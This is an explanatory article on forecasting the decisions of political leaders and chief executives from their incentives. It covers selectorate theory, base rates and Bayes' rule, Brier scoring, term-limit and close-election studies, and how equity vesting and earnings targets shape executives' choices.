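# Forecasting the decisions of political and business leaders from their incentives

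## What a forecast from incentives claims

Forecasting a leader's decisions from incentives means predicting what a president, minister or chief executive will do by asking what that person stands to gain or lose from each option. Diplomats, intelligence analysts, investors and journalists do this all the time, mostly without writing anything down, and a few people do it formally. In the late 1970s, the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita began forecasting political and business disputes with computer models that use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. In *The Predictioneer's Game* (2009), the Carnegie Council's transcript of a talk about this work, he says that people's behaviour becomes predictable once you work out what they want, what they believe about others and about their situation, and what stands in their way.

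### Incentives, preferences, beliefs and constraints

An *incentive* is a gain or loss that a decision-maker can expect from choosing one option over another. Suppose a prime minister is three years into a five-year term, leads the polls and has the right to call an early election. The chance of a new term is an incentive to call one, while the risk of losing the remaining two years is an incentive to wait. *The Electoral Benefits of Opportunistic Election Timing*, by the political scientists Schleiter and Tavits, examines 318 parliamentary elections in 27 European countries from 1945 to 2013. It estimates that governments gain as much as five percentage points of the vote by picking a favourable moment, though a quarter of the prime ministers in the data who picked their moment still lost office.

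A *preference* is a ranking of outcomes. *Preferences* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats it as a subjective comparison of the form "this agent prefers X to Y", where the agent can be one person or a group. Our prime minister may rank a second term above everything else, or rank passing a pension reform above a second term. Wanting an early election usually follows from a preference about outcomes and a *belief* about what an election would bring, rather than being a preference in this sense itself.

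A leader's decision can depend heavily on the leader's beliefs. Alastair Smith, whose theory Schleiter and Tavits discuss, argued that a popular government should call an early election when it expects its popularity to fall, and not merely because it is popular, since it would be giving up time in office. On this account, two prime ministers with the same ambition and the same poll lead will choose differently if only one of them expects a recession.

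A *constraint* is anything that removes an option or makes its drawbacks too great, such as a law, a shortage of money, or other people who can refuse. A Norwegian prime minister with an identical poll lead cannot call an early election, because Norway's constitution gives no one that power.

An *interest* is what would leave someone better off, whether or not they see it, and a leader's interest can differ from the country's. When a questioner at the Carnegie Council suggested that leaders might come to see how educating girls serves their countries, Bueno de Mesquita called it a fundamental error to infer a leader's action from the country's interest. Widespread education is good for a country, but an autocrat may fear that educated people will form a rival elite. A *decision* is the choice itself, separate from its outcome, so a forecaster can be right that a prime minister will call an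 election even if the prime minister then loses it.

The same terms apply to a chief executive who receives a takeover offer. The decision is whether to back it. A payout on completion is an incentive to accept, and the loss of the job is an incentive to refuse. Ranking running an independent company above the money is a preference, and expecting a higher bidder next month is a belief. The need for the board's approval is a constraint. The shareholders' interest may lie in a sale that the executive dislikes.

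### The argument behind the forecast

Written out, nearly every forecast of this kind has the same shape:

1. This person or body decides the matter.
2. They want X more than the alternatives to X.
3. They believe that option O serves X.
4. They are able to do O.
5. Therefore they will probably do O.

In conversation people tend to state only one of these premises ("an election now would obviously help her") and leave the rest to the listener. But they need different kinds of evidence. A constitution or a company's articles may settle the first, while the third is about what the leader believes, and forecasters often get it wrong by substituting their own beliefs for the leader's.

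Getting from the premises to the conclusion also requires an assumption about how people act. Moravcsik (2022) states a common version for international politics, that leaders look for the most efficient means to whatever their ends may be. This is stronger than premise 3, because O has to be better than the other ways of getting X, not merely help. It doesn't require the ends to be selfish, though many people suppose it does. Bueno de Mesquita adds that a rational person doesn't work through every possibility, since calculating takes time and effort.

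Premise 4 covers both opportunity and ability, which the social theorist Jon Elster separates in *Explaining Social Behavior*. His example is soldiers who have advanced equipment but no training in its use. In most of the cases he discusses, an action requires desire, opportunity and ability, and happens when all three are present.

### Who decides

The decider in premise 1 may be a cabinet, a board, a party faction or a set of bodies that can each block the others, though forecasters often name the person at the top of the organisation chart. Researchers on foreign policy sort deciders into predominant leaders, single groups and coalitions of independent actors. *People and Processes in Foreign Policymaking* (Beasley and Hermann, 2001) reports on 65 case studies, of which 26 had a predominant leader, 24 a single group and 15 a coalition. Important decisions that no single leader made were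 therefore not hard to find, though the figures don't measure how common each type is, because the project picked cases to illustrate all three.

Hermann, in *Resolve, Accept or Avoid*, offers a usable test of whether a strong leader surrounded by advisers is the decider. The leader passes as long as he or she alone can commit the regime's resources and has not handed the decision to the advisers, formally or tacitly. No one passes this test in a coalition as Stempel and co-authors describe it. They expect to find coalitions in parliamentary democracies with multiparty cabinets, among other places.

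A prime minister's legal powers can help forecast early elections. Schleiter and Tavits scored the prime minister's power to bring about an election from 0, as in Norway, to 10, as in Britain from 1945 to 2011. That score alone accounted for about 40% of the variation between regular elections and opportunistic ones, which governments triggered to exploit good conditions. A forecaster can look up the score without knowing anything about the prime minister's character. According to *Presidential influence on parliamentary election timing*, most presidents in parliamentary and semi-presidential democracies also have constitutional powers to influence an early election.

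When a group makes the decision, premise 2 can fail in a way that it can't for a consistent individual. Imagine a cabinet of three equal factions choosing between an election now, an election in spring and serving out the term. The first faction ranks them in that order. The second prefers spring, then the full term, then now. The third prefers the full term, then now, then spring. Two factions out of three prefer now to spring, two prefer spring to the full term, and two prefer the full term to now. The cabinet as a whole therefore has no most preferred option, and what it does will depend on who sets the agenda and who gives way. Models that combine several actors deal with these factors.

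### Why the conclusion is weaker than the premises

Suppose the evidence for each premise is good, and a forecaster is 85% sure of every one. If the premises are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true tells you nothing about the others, the chance that all four are true is

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.52.

Even when each of the four premises looks nearly safe, the chance that all of them hold is barely above 50%. Splitting premise 4 into opportunity and ability, at 85% each, lowers that chance to 44%.

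Independence is often a doubtful assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) sets out a theorem of Patrick Suppes that doesn't require it. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. Here that sum is four times 15%, or 60%, so even in the worst case the conclusion has a probability of at least 40%. In the best case, the premises are either all true or all false, and the chance that all four hold is 85%, which is the highest possible because it can't exceed the probability of the least likely premise.

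These figures give the chance that this particular argument holds, not the probability of O, which can happen for other reasons. A prime minister who doesn't want an early election may still face one because a coalition partner has walked out. In the European data, 88 elections followed the actual or imminent failure of a government, and 44 were opportunistic. A forecast of O must therefore include the cases where a premise fails but O happens anyway. If O is certain when all four premises hold and has a 10% chance when at least one fails, its probability is 0.52 + 0.48 × 0.10, or about 57%. The 10% has to be estimated from how often such events happen and can't be worked out from the leader's motives.

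Adding an event to a forecast can make it seem more likely. In 1982, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, since the suspension happens whenever both do. Yet the typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both.

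Motives have the same effect. Tversky and Kahneman gave students a sketch of a businessman under police investigation and a list of possible findings to rank by likelihood. When the list included "killed one of his employees", 23% of the students ranked that above his being a drug addict. When the list added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police, 50% did. Similarly, "she will call an election to escape the coming recession" is more convincing than "she will call an election" but less likely to be true.

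Their work also suggests that people make this kind of error less often when they estimate numbers of cases instead of percentages. In a question about heart attacks and age, 65% of respondents made the error when they estimated percentages. The share fell to 25% when they estimated how many men out of 100 fitted each description, and to 11% when they first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55.

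### Base rates and reference classes

A *reference class* is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to be a useful comparison, and the *base rate* is the share of those cases in which the outcome being forecast occurred. In *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, the think tank fp21's review of more than 100 books and articles, Thomas Scherer calls starting from the base rate a core principle of good forecasting.

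Choosing a class is difficult because one event belongs to many. Of the 318 European elections, 44 (14%) were opportunistic. Another 88 followed a government's failure, which brings the share of early elections to 42%. Schleiter and Tavits report in *Voter Reactions to Incumbent Opportunism* that about half of Canada's postwar elections were opportunistic. A forecaster should count the failures when predicting only whether an election will be early, but not when predicting whether a prime minister will call one to take advantage of good conditions. If that prime minister is free to call an early election, it makes little sense to include Norway, which doesn't allow them, in either class.

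These are also shares of elections, while most forecasts have a deadline. If the parliaments in such a class lasted three years on average, one opportunistic election in seven would mean one about every 21 years, or roughly a 5% chance in any given year. A forecast of 14% for the next twelve months would be almost three times too high. Counting opportunistic elections also takes judgment. Schleiter and Tavits found 43 elections with signs of both opportunism and failure, and had to decide which predominated.

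### A worked example

A forecaster wants to estimate the chance that a hypothetical prime minister, who has the right to dissolve parliament, will call an election within twelve months. In this example, governments did so in 20% of comparable cases. The evidence about her incentives is that her party has a large lead and her finance ministry expects a slowdown. The forecaster has to decide how far this evidence should move the forecast from 20%.

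The forecast depends on how much more often such evidence appears before an early election than when none follows. Suppose it was present in 60% of cases with an early election and 20% of cases without one, making it three times as likely when an election is coming. In 100 comparable cases, 20 have an early election, and 12 of those have the evidence. Of the 80 without an early election, 16 have it. An early election therefore followed in 12 of the 28 cases that resemble hers, which gives a forecast of about 43%.

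The same sum is quicker in odds. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = 1/4 × 3 = 3/4,

and odds of 3 to 4 are a probability of 3/7. With the same evidence, a base rate of 5% would rise only to about 14%, and a base rate of 50% would rise to 75%.

Explanations based on incentives tend to leave out the 16 cases in which the leader had the motive but did not act. If governments that serve out their terms have large poll leads and gloomy forecasts just as often as those that call early elections, the ratio is 1 and the evidence should not change the forecast, however convincing the motive. A forecaster who has already limited the reference class to governments with large poll leads should not raise the forecast because this government has one, since that would count the same evidence twice.

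### Scoring the forecast

Was 43% a good forecast? A single case can't settle that, because either result is compatible with it. Over many questions, forecasters can compare their probabilities with what happened, provided that each question has a deadline and a clear test of yes or no. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For each possible outcome, take the probability that the forecaster gave it, subtract 1 if it happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the difference; then add up the squares. Lower is better. In this original version the score runs from 0, for complete confidence in what happened, to 2, for complete confidence in what didn't. (Many people use a version for yes-or-no questions that is half as large, so scores from different sources need checking before anyone compares them.)

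If the prime minister calls the election, the 43% forecast scores (0.43 − 1)² + (0.57 − 0)², or about 0.65. If she doesn't, it scores about 0.37. If a forecaster meets many such cases and elections follow in 43% of them, saying 43% each time gives an average score of 0.49. Ignoring the incentives and sticking to the 20% base rate gives 0.59. A forecaster who finds the motive compelling enough to say 80% gets 0.77, which is worse than ignoring the incentives. Saying 50% each time would score 0.50, only slightly worse than the careful forecast, because 43% is close to 50%.

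## What political leaders need in order to stay in office

Forecasts of politicians' decisions usually start from the assumption that politicians want to stay in office. They may have other aims too, but a president who wants to protect forests or enrich a relative can do more about it in office than out. So a forecaster who knows little about a leader's private aims can begin by asking whose support the leader needs and what would make those people withdraw it.

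Electoral rules don't always show whose support a leader needs. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001) say in *Political Competition and Economic Growth* that a local patron could deliver a bloc of votes in many Indian constituencies, so party leaders had to satisfy a few patrons rather than many voters. They make the same point about Chicago under Mayor Daley and Mexico under the PRI, which governed until 2000. A forecaster who looked only at the electoral rules in such places would expect too much spending on schools and too few favours.

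### The winning coalition and the selectorate

The same researchers developed this way of thinking into *selectorate theory*, which focuses on the sizes of two groups. The *selectorate*, of size S, is everyone who has a formal part in choosing the leader and could join the winning coalition. The *winning coalition*, of size W, is the group whose support the leader must keep to stay in office.

When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate consisted of 197 barons and the pope. In the Soviet Union, the selectorate was close to the whole electorate, since almost any citizen had a tiny chance of rising to prominence, but the coalition was small. Iraq under Saddam Hussein also had universal suffrage, but he depended on the Republican Guard and his own kinsmen. Bill Clinton's coalition in 1992 was much larger, at least 38% of the voters, because he needed to beat George Bush's share.

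A leader can reward supporters with two kinds of goods. *Public goods*, such as national security, courts and public health, benefit everyone in the country. *Private goods*, such as government contracts or permission to take bribes, go only to members of the leader's coalition. Supporters stay with the leader as long as they expect to get at least as much from the leader as from a rival.

The size of W determines which kind of reward is better value for the leader. Suppose a government has a budget of 1,000. A unit of public goods costs 100, however many people enjoy it, while giving every supporter a unit of private goods costs W, because the leader has to buy one for each of the W supporters. Let g be the units of public goods and z the units of private goods that each supporter receives, and let a supporter's satisfaction be √g + √z, so that the first units of either kind are worth more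 than later ones. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, January 2026) uses this formula and the same kind of budget in its examples.

To get the most satisfaction for the money, the leader should spend until an extra unit of money adds as much through public goods as through private ones. That happens when

1/(2 × 100 × √g) = 1/(2 × W × √z).

Together with the budget, 100g + Wz = 1,000, this means that the share of the budget that goes to public goods is W/(W + 100). That share is 20% for a coalition of 25 and 80% for a coalition of 400.

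| | W = 25 | W = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on public goods | 200 | 800 |
| Spending on private goods | 800 | 200 |
| Units of public goods | 2 | 8 |
| Private goods per supporter | 32 | 0.5 |
| Each supporter's satisfaction | 7.07 | 3.54 |

The two leaders have the same budget and both want to stay in office, but they choose opposite policies. If the leader with 25 supporters copied the other's spending, each supporter's satisfaction would fall from 7.07 to 5.66, and a rival could win them over by promising to restore the favours.

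The lower the ratio W/S, the riskier it is for a supporter to desert the leader. A supporter who helps a rival into power will get the new government's public goods like everyone, but will get private goods only if included in the new coalition. If the rival picks W people at random from the selectorate, the supporter's chance of being included is W/S. That chance is 50% in a junta with W = 25 and S = 50, and 1% in a one-party state with W = 25 and S = 2,500.

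If the rival offers the best package in the table and there is only one round, deserting is worth √2 + 0.5 × √32, or 4.24, to a member of the junta, and √2 + 0.01 × √32, or 1.47, to a member of the one-party coalition. The incumbent only has to match that value, which costs 360 in the junta and about 43 in the one-party state, and can keep the rest of the 1,000. With 400 supporters in a selectorate of 800, the incumbent has to spend 810. The published models run over many rounds, but the same logic applies. When W is small and S is large, supporters are loyal and cheap to keep, so the leader has plenty left to steal.

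Leaders and their supporters therefore want different institutions. A leader who cares only about staying in office should prefer a small coalition in a large selectorate, which in practice often means rigged elections with universal suffrage. Coalition members do better when the coalition is a large share of the selectorate (a high W/S), as in a junta or a democracy.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues compared how long leaders lasted under good and bad policies. They defined good performers as leaders who combined peace with exceptional income growth, and bad performers as those whose countries had an exceptionally large black-market premium on foreign currency, which they took as a sign of private rewards. Among leaders with small coalitions, bad performers had a 10% chance of lasting at least 19 years, while good performers had the same chance of lasting at least 13.5 years. With large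 coalitions, the figures were 8 years for bad performers and 12.5 for good ones. But the median small-coalition leader lasted longer with good policy, 5 years against 4. These figures suggest that a new autocrat gains a little by governing well, so a forecaster shouldn't expect looting from the first day.

Their most vivid case is Leopold II, who was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909 and personally owned the Congo Free State for most of that time. In Belgium he depended on an elected government, and he backed wider voting rights, public works and laws protecting women and children. In the Congo he depended on a hired army, and his rule, which relied on slave labour, killed perhaps 10 million people. It is rare to be able to compare the same leader in two systems, but much else differed between these two, since the Congolese were colonial subjects and the Belgians were not. The researchers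 chose the case as an illustration rather than a test.

### Does coalition size predict policy?

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) presented the full version of the theory, with a long series of statistical tests. A large winning coalition seemed to go with nearly every good outcome, including literacy, civil liberties and economic growth. But W, the size of the coalition, might simply measure democracy, since the book derived it from standard data on democracy and it had a correlation of about 0.8 with democracy scores.

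To show that W, the size of the winning coalition, matters in its own right, a researcher has to put W and democracy in the same regression. *The Logic of Political Survival* instead used W and a leftover, the part of each country's democracy score that W and S, the size of the selectorate, couldn't account for. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) showed that this doesn't control for democracy. The leftover is uncorrelated with W by construction, so the estimate for W is the same as if the researcher had left democracy out, and everything that W and democracy share is attributed to W.

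When Clarke and Stone reran the tests with the actual scores, 33 of 70 estimates for coalition size either lost statistical significance or became significant in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect in 64 of the 70. Government spending fell as coalition size increased, although the theory predicts that it should rise. The book had estimated that the largest coalitions added nearly 13.5 years to life expectancy compared with the smallest, which Clarke and Stone found was more than four times too high. They acknowledged that the theory might be right and the data at fault, since the measure of coalition size could take only five values and the measure of selectorate size only three.

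*Retesting Selectorate Theory* (Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2008) concedes the point about method and reports new tests without the residuals. W was significant in the predicted direction for 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits, and for 25 of the 31 it explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did. These results are much better for the theory than Clarke and Stone's, though they come from researchers testing their own theory.

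Bueno de Mesquita and Smith have since replaced the measure as well. *A new indicator of coalition size* (2022) builds the new one from the data of V-Dem, a project in which country experts rate political institutions. The new measure generally did better than eight common measures of regime type across 30 measures of policy, including in comparisons among autocracies alone.

Melnick and colleagues use the new measure to ask whether policy also changes as a leader's time in office grows. In their model, a new leader takes support from anyone who offers it and only gradually learns whom to trust. Suppose the leader trusts half of the coalition at the start, and each year has a 30% chance of finding out any given supporter in the other half. A supporter's risk of dismissal in the first year is then 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. Ten years later the leader trusts about 97% of the coalition, and the risk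 is under 1%. The leader can offer less to supporters who feel safe, and can shift what remains towards private goods.

They test this on 165 countries from 1970 to 2019. Moving from a fairly small coalition to a fairly large one (from 0.4 to 0.8 on their scale) raises total rewards by about one standard deviation, while moving from a leader's first year to the tenth lowers them by about 13% of a standard deviation. So coalition size matters far more than time in office. The tenure effect is also fragile. When they compare each leader only with that leader's own earlier years, it remains significant for freedom of assembly and torture but not for the other measures. Another reason for caution is that V-Dem's experts supply both the main policy ratings and the data behind W, so an expert who thinks well of a government may rate it highly on both.

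Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues (2025) tried to measure coalitions directly in *Behind the Throne*, drawing on about 1,000 country experts to estimate the size and social make-up of the groups behind some 2,000 regimes since 1789. Coalitions in autocracies varied a lot in size, and formal institutions explained only part of the variation. Inferring W from an autocracy's institutions, as the early tests did, will therefore often give the wrong answer. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a critique of the theory's use on autocracies, goes further and questions whether W and S mean much where no formal rules govern how power changes hands.

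The direct measures also link larger support coalitions to longer-lasting regimes, even among autocracies, as Kiflemariam and Knutsen (2026) report in *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival*. This seems to contradict the theory, but a regime is a set of rules for choosing leaders, and it can outlast many of them, as Britain's has. A large coalition can help a regime last and still make it harder for its leader to stay in office.

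They also find that larger coalitions are associated with fewer popular uprisings but not with fewer military coups. This fits Smith's (2022) prediction that leaders widen their coalition when they mainly fear a revolt and narrow it when they mainly fear a coup. Two autocrats with coalitions of the same size may therefore change them in opposite directions, depending on which threat each believes is greater.

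All of these tests concern averages over countries and years. W changes slowly, so it can help a forecaster guess what kind of budget a government will pass, and whether it will respond to a bad harvest with food aid or soldiers. It is much less useful for predicting whether a particular president will sign a particular bill next month.

### Leaders who cannot run again

If the wish to stay in office drives policy, leaders should behave differently once they can't stay. Researchers can use term limits to test this without knowing what a leader thinks.

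Besley and Case (1995), in *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?*, compared US governors between 1950 and 1986 who could run again with those barred by term limits. Term limits affected taxes and spending only when the governor was a Democrat. In an earlier version, Besley and Case also found effects on minimum wages and workers' compensation. The party difference is hard to explain if every politician has the same reason to please voters. It suggests that governors of the two parties act differently when they can't run again.

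The effect of term limits faded in later decades, but the simple comparison could be missing it. In a state with a two-term limit, a governor who can't run again has already won re-election, so is certainly more experienced than the average newcomer and probably more able. That ability can hide the effect of weaker incentives. *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* separates the two effects by using differences in states' term limits. Among governors in the same term, those who could run again had higher growth and lower taxes, spending and borrowing costs than those who couldn't. Re-elected governors also did better on these measures than first-termers with the same eligibility to run again. The two effects were similar in size, so a forecaster who looks only at incentives will misjudge an experienced governor in a last term.

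Corruption is a more direct test, because hardly any voter wants it. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) used government audits to measure it in Brazilian municipalities. Mayors who could stand for re-election misappropriated 27% fewer resources than mayors who couldn't, and the difference was larger where people had less access to information. This is strong evidence that the prospect of re-election affects mayors' behavior, but those who could stand again still misappropriated about 73% as much as those who couldn't.

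Smart and Sturm argue in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability* that leaders move towards the policies they privately prefer when the incentive to win re-election weakens. If that's right, a forecast for a last term should give more weight to what the politician believed before taking office and less to the polls. It should also treat the first-term record with care, since some of those decisions may reflect what voters wanted rather than the politician's own views.

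### Changing a politician's votes or changing the politician

Term limits remove the incentive to seek re-election, but for most politicians that incentive only varies in strength. A common forecast is that a legislator with a shaky seat will move towards the other party's voters. *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* (Lee, Moretti and Butler, 2004) tested a version of this forecast on the US House of Representatives.

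Districts where Democrats are strong differ from other districts in many ways, which makes them hard to compare, so Lee and colleagues studied very close elections. When a Democrat wins by a few hundred votes, the result is nearly a matter of luck, and districts that Democrats barely won should closely resemble districts they barely lost. The winner then enters the next election with the real advantage of being the incumbent, so close elections give one party that advantage almost at random.

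Suppose, with invented numbers, that Democrats cast 80% of their votes on the liberal side and Republicans 30%, and that a narrow Democratic win now raises the party's chance of holding the seat after the next election from 25% to 75%. If no legislator adjusts to the party's new strength, the average share of liberal votes in the following Congress will still rise by 0.5 × 50 = 25 percentage points, because Democrats will hold more of the seats. If legislators do adjust, and Republicans who win in these districts move left to protect themselves, the rise should be larger than 25 points.

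Lee and colleagues found that a large increase in one party's electoral strength had no effect on how a given legislator voted. They concluded that voters "merely elect policies" by choosing between candidates. Their explanation is that candidates can't credibly promise to compromise once in office. Button repeated the analysis with newer methods in *A Replication of 'Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?'* and got the same results.

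Legislators who keep voting the same way when a general election gets tighter may be following their convictions, but they may also be responding to other incentives. Party leaders, donors and primary voters can all influence a legislator's votes, and what they want stays the same however close the general election is.

*How Do Voters Matter?* offers contrary evidence from the redrawing of congressional districts in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, which changed the mix of voters representatives faced. More Democratic voters in a district led to more left-wing voting in Congress, partly because a Democrat was more likely to hold the seat, but also because individual representatives changed how they voted. The two findings may be compatible, because a narrow win gives a party an advantage among the same voters, while a new boundary brings in voters with different opinions. A redrawn district is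 therefore a better reason to expect a legislator's votes to change than a narrow win at the last election. Without some such change, it is safer to expect the legislator to vote as before.

### Options that leaders rule out

Most of these results make sense if leaders consider only options that would let them survive politically, and choose among those based on their other aims. The political scientist Alex Mintz built his *poliheuristic theory* of foreign policy decisions on this idea. According to the theory, which Mintz (2004) sets out in *How Do Leaders Make Decisions?*, a leader first rejects any option that is unacceptable on a critical dimension, usually domestic politics, and only then compares the remaining options more carefully.

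The first step is *noncompensatory*, meaning that a high score elsewhere can't make up for a failing score on politics. Suppose a president has to respond to a border attack and rates three options from 0 to 10.

| | Domestic politics | Security | Economy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a concession | 1 | 9 | 9 | 19 |
| Impose sanctions | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| Launch air strikes | 7 | 6 | 2 | 15 |

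A forecaster who adds up the scores will predict a concession. But if the president rejects any option that scores below 3 on politics, the concession is ruled out and the president will choose sanctions. Accounting for this cutoff helps correct forecasts that assume leaders weigh every consideration against the others. A leader can refuse even to consider an option that is excellent for the country, and for the leader in most respects, if it scores too low on politics.

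The forecast depends on the cut-off. If the president rejects anything below 6, only air strikes remain. The main weakness in the evidence is that someone who already knows what the president did can nearly always find a cut-off that fits. In *Applied Decision Analysis*, Mintz counts more than 40 articles and chapters that use the theory, and introduces case studies of decisions by Jimmy Carter, Bill Clinton, Mikhail Gorbachev, Pervez Musharraf and Saddam Hussein. He considers these strong support. But the researchers already knew what each leader had decided, and a leader's choice of an option is itself a reason to classify it as politically acceptable.

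A fairer test would have forecasters write down which options they think are politically fatal before the leader decides, and then count how often leaders choose one anyway. Until someone has done that on a large scale, it is safer to give such options a low probability than to rule them out. Leaders can misread public opinion, as the European prime ministers who lost early elections they had called presumably did, and some knowingly take the risk. If five options seem equally likely, each starts at 20%. If two of them look fatal, a forecaster might cut those to 5% each and raise the other three to 30% each.

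## What corporate leaders are rewarded for

Chief executives, like politicians, must keep their jobs to do most of what they want, and most of them depend for their jobs on a board of directors that shareholders elect. A forecaster can look up far more about what a chief executive stands to gain than about what a politician does, because regulators make listed companies publish it. In the United States, the main document is the proxy statement, which companies send to shareholders before they vote. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) relies on a 2006 rule that makes companies list each share and option award a top executive holds. These documents show what executives gain from an outcome, and those incentives may not match the plans and pledges they announce.

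### Reading the public documents

Salary is usually the least informative part of an executive's pay, since the executive receives it regardless of results unless dismissed. A bonus depends on results, and its thresholds can matter more than its size. Suppose a bonus pays nothing if profit is below $190 million, $1 million at $190 million, and more up to a maximum at $220 million. An executive who expects a profit of $189 million has a strong reason to raise it by $1 million. One who expects $150 million or $240 million gains no bonus from raising this year's profit a little, and may prefer to delay some of it until next year.

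Most of the rest is equity. A *share grant* gives the executive shares that they can't sell until the shares *vest*, which happens when a waiting period ends or the company hits a target. An *option* is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so it pays only if the share price rises above that. Most grants take three to five years to vest fully, and executives who leave earlier generally lose what hasn't vested. Equity that is years from vesting therefore gives executives a reason to keep the job, and as the vesting date approaches, they have more reason to care about the short-term share price.

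Many companies also require executives to hold shares worth a multiple of their salary, and usually only vested shares count. When a new batch vests, executives can sell some shares without breaking the rule. Form 4, which US executives file when they trade their own company's shares, shows whether they sold.

The proxy statement also lists the directors, the largest shareholders and the votes each one controls. A forecaster can use it to work out who could remove the chief executive and whether an investor with a large stake is likely to try. Loan agreements show the pressure from lenders. They often contain *covenants*, which are promises to keep debt and earnings within certain limits.

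### How pay responds to the share price

The *delta* of an option is the change in its value when the share price rises by $1, and it is between 0 and 1. Suppose a chief executive holds 100,000 shares and 100,000 options, each with a delta of 0.6, when the share price is $50. The options gain as much from a $1 rise as 60,000 shares would, so the whole holding gains $160,000. If the share price fell by 10%, the executive would lose roughly $800,000, which may be more than a year's bonus.

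An option's value also rises with *volatility*, the size of the swings in the share price, because the owner gains from a large rise but can't lose more than the option's value in a large fall. Suppose an executive's options let them buy shares at $50 and expire just after the results of a plan come in. The executive can choose a steady plan or a risky one, each equally likely to go well or badly.

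| | Steady plan | Risky plan |
|---|---|---|
| Share price if it goes badly | $45 | $25 |
| Share price if it goes well | $55 | $69 |
| Average share price | $50 | $47 |
| Executive's holding if it goes badly | $4.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Executive's holding if it goes well | $6.0 million | $8.8 million |
| Executive's average holding | $5.25 million | $5.65 million |

The risky plan costs shareholders 6% on average and earns the executive 8% more, but the executive may still not choose it. If this holding is all the executive owns, and satisfaction grows with the square root of wealth, the steady plan is worth as much to them as a certain $5.22 million, and the risky plan as much as a certain $5.17 million. The same executive with another $50 million in the bank would prefer the risky plan. So a forecaster can't infer an executive's appetite for risk from the options alone, and the executive's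 other wealth is often not public.

### Shares that are about to vest

An executive who is about to sell shares has a reason to want a high price now, even if getting one harms the company later. To test whether executives act on this, Edmans, Fang and Lewellen compared companies' investment with the dates when executives' shares vest, rather than with their share sales. A chief executive who privately expects bad years may sell shares and also cut investment, without either causing the other. Boards mostly set vesting dates several years in advance, when they could hardly know the company's prospects for a particular quarter.

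Their main sample uses data for 2006 to 2010 and has 26,724 observations, each for one chief executive of a US company in one quarter. For each quarter they added up the shares and options due to vest, weighting each option by its delta (the change in its value when the share price changes by $1), and compared each company's investment growth in quarters with more and less vesting. An increase of one standard deviation in vesting equity was associated with $140,000 more in share sales by the chief executive. Growth in research spending and net capital expenditure was also lower, by 0.2% of the company's assets a year. That was 11% of the average rate of investment, or about $1.8 million a year for the median company.

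One explanation is that executives sacrifice good long-term projects to lift short-term earnings. Another is that executives normally invest too much, and concern for the share price curbs this. Edmans and colleagues found no sign that costs or sales growth improved at the same time, as they might if the executive were making the company more efficient. A third explanation is that boards schedule vesting for periods when they expect fewer investment opportunities. The researchers tested this by counting only grants at least two years old, since a board would struggle to foresee a weak quarter that far ahead, and the result held.

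This is good evidence that pay affects decisions, but weaker evidence that the decisions harm the company, because investment figures don't show which projects were worthwhile. *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (2019), a follow-up paper, treats showing that the cuts harm the company as a separate problem from showing that incentives cause them.

The effect is modest, probably because executives also own a lot that hasn't vested. The average amount vesting in a quarter was $785,000, while the average chief executive had about $5.7 million unvested. If they seriously damaged the company, most would lose more on their unvested holdings than they could gain on those vesting that quarter.

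Executives can also raise their company's share price by choosing when to release good news. In *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months*, Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues (2018) used vesting schedules to predict when chief executives would sell shares. In those months, companies released 20% more discretionary news (announcements whose timing they could choose). Only positive news increased, and releases fell in the months before and after. The share price rose temporarily, and a 2014 version of the paper reports that chief executives sold shortly after the news.

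The timing of a corporate leader's decision may be easier to predict than its substance. Moving an announcement by three weeks costs the company little and probably won't alarm the board, whereas cancelling a research programme might be expensive and worry the directors.

### Pressure to meet earnings targets

Executives can worry about the next set of results even when they have no shares about to vest. *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) reports a survey of 401 financial executives and interviews with another 20. Most were chief financial officers. When asked what their company might do if it looked likely to miss an earnings target, 80% agreed that it would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and about 55% agreed that it would delay a new project, even at a small loss of value.

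The survey also described a project with a 16% return at a company whose capital cost 12%, so the project was worth doing. Analysts expected the company to earn $1.90 a share that quarter. If the project would lower earnings from $2.00 to $1.90, still enough to meet the forecast, the executives on average put the chance of going ahead at 80%. If it would lower earnings from $1.90 to $1.80, the average fell to 59%.

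Executives seem to dislike reporting lower earnings even when they will miss the target anyway. When a project would cut earnings from $1.40 to $1.30, the average chance of taking it on was only 52%, even though rejecting it would not have let the company meet the target. Graham and colleagues had expected the chance to be higher. A forecaster therefore shouldn't assume that the pressure to report higher earnings ends once a company is sure to miss its target.

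Executives described bonuses as a minor motive for meeting earnings benchmarks. About 86% agreed that meeting them builds credibility with investors, 82% that it supports the share price and 77% that it helps management's reputation. Only 40% agreed that it helps employees earn bonuses. Interviewees explained that internal bonus targets are often higher than analysts' forecasts, so meeting the forecast may not earn a bonus. They worried more about their careers. One said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Graham and colleagues acknowledge that executives may find it easier to admit to worrying about the share price than about their bonuses.

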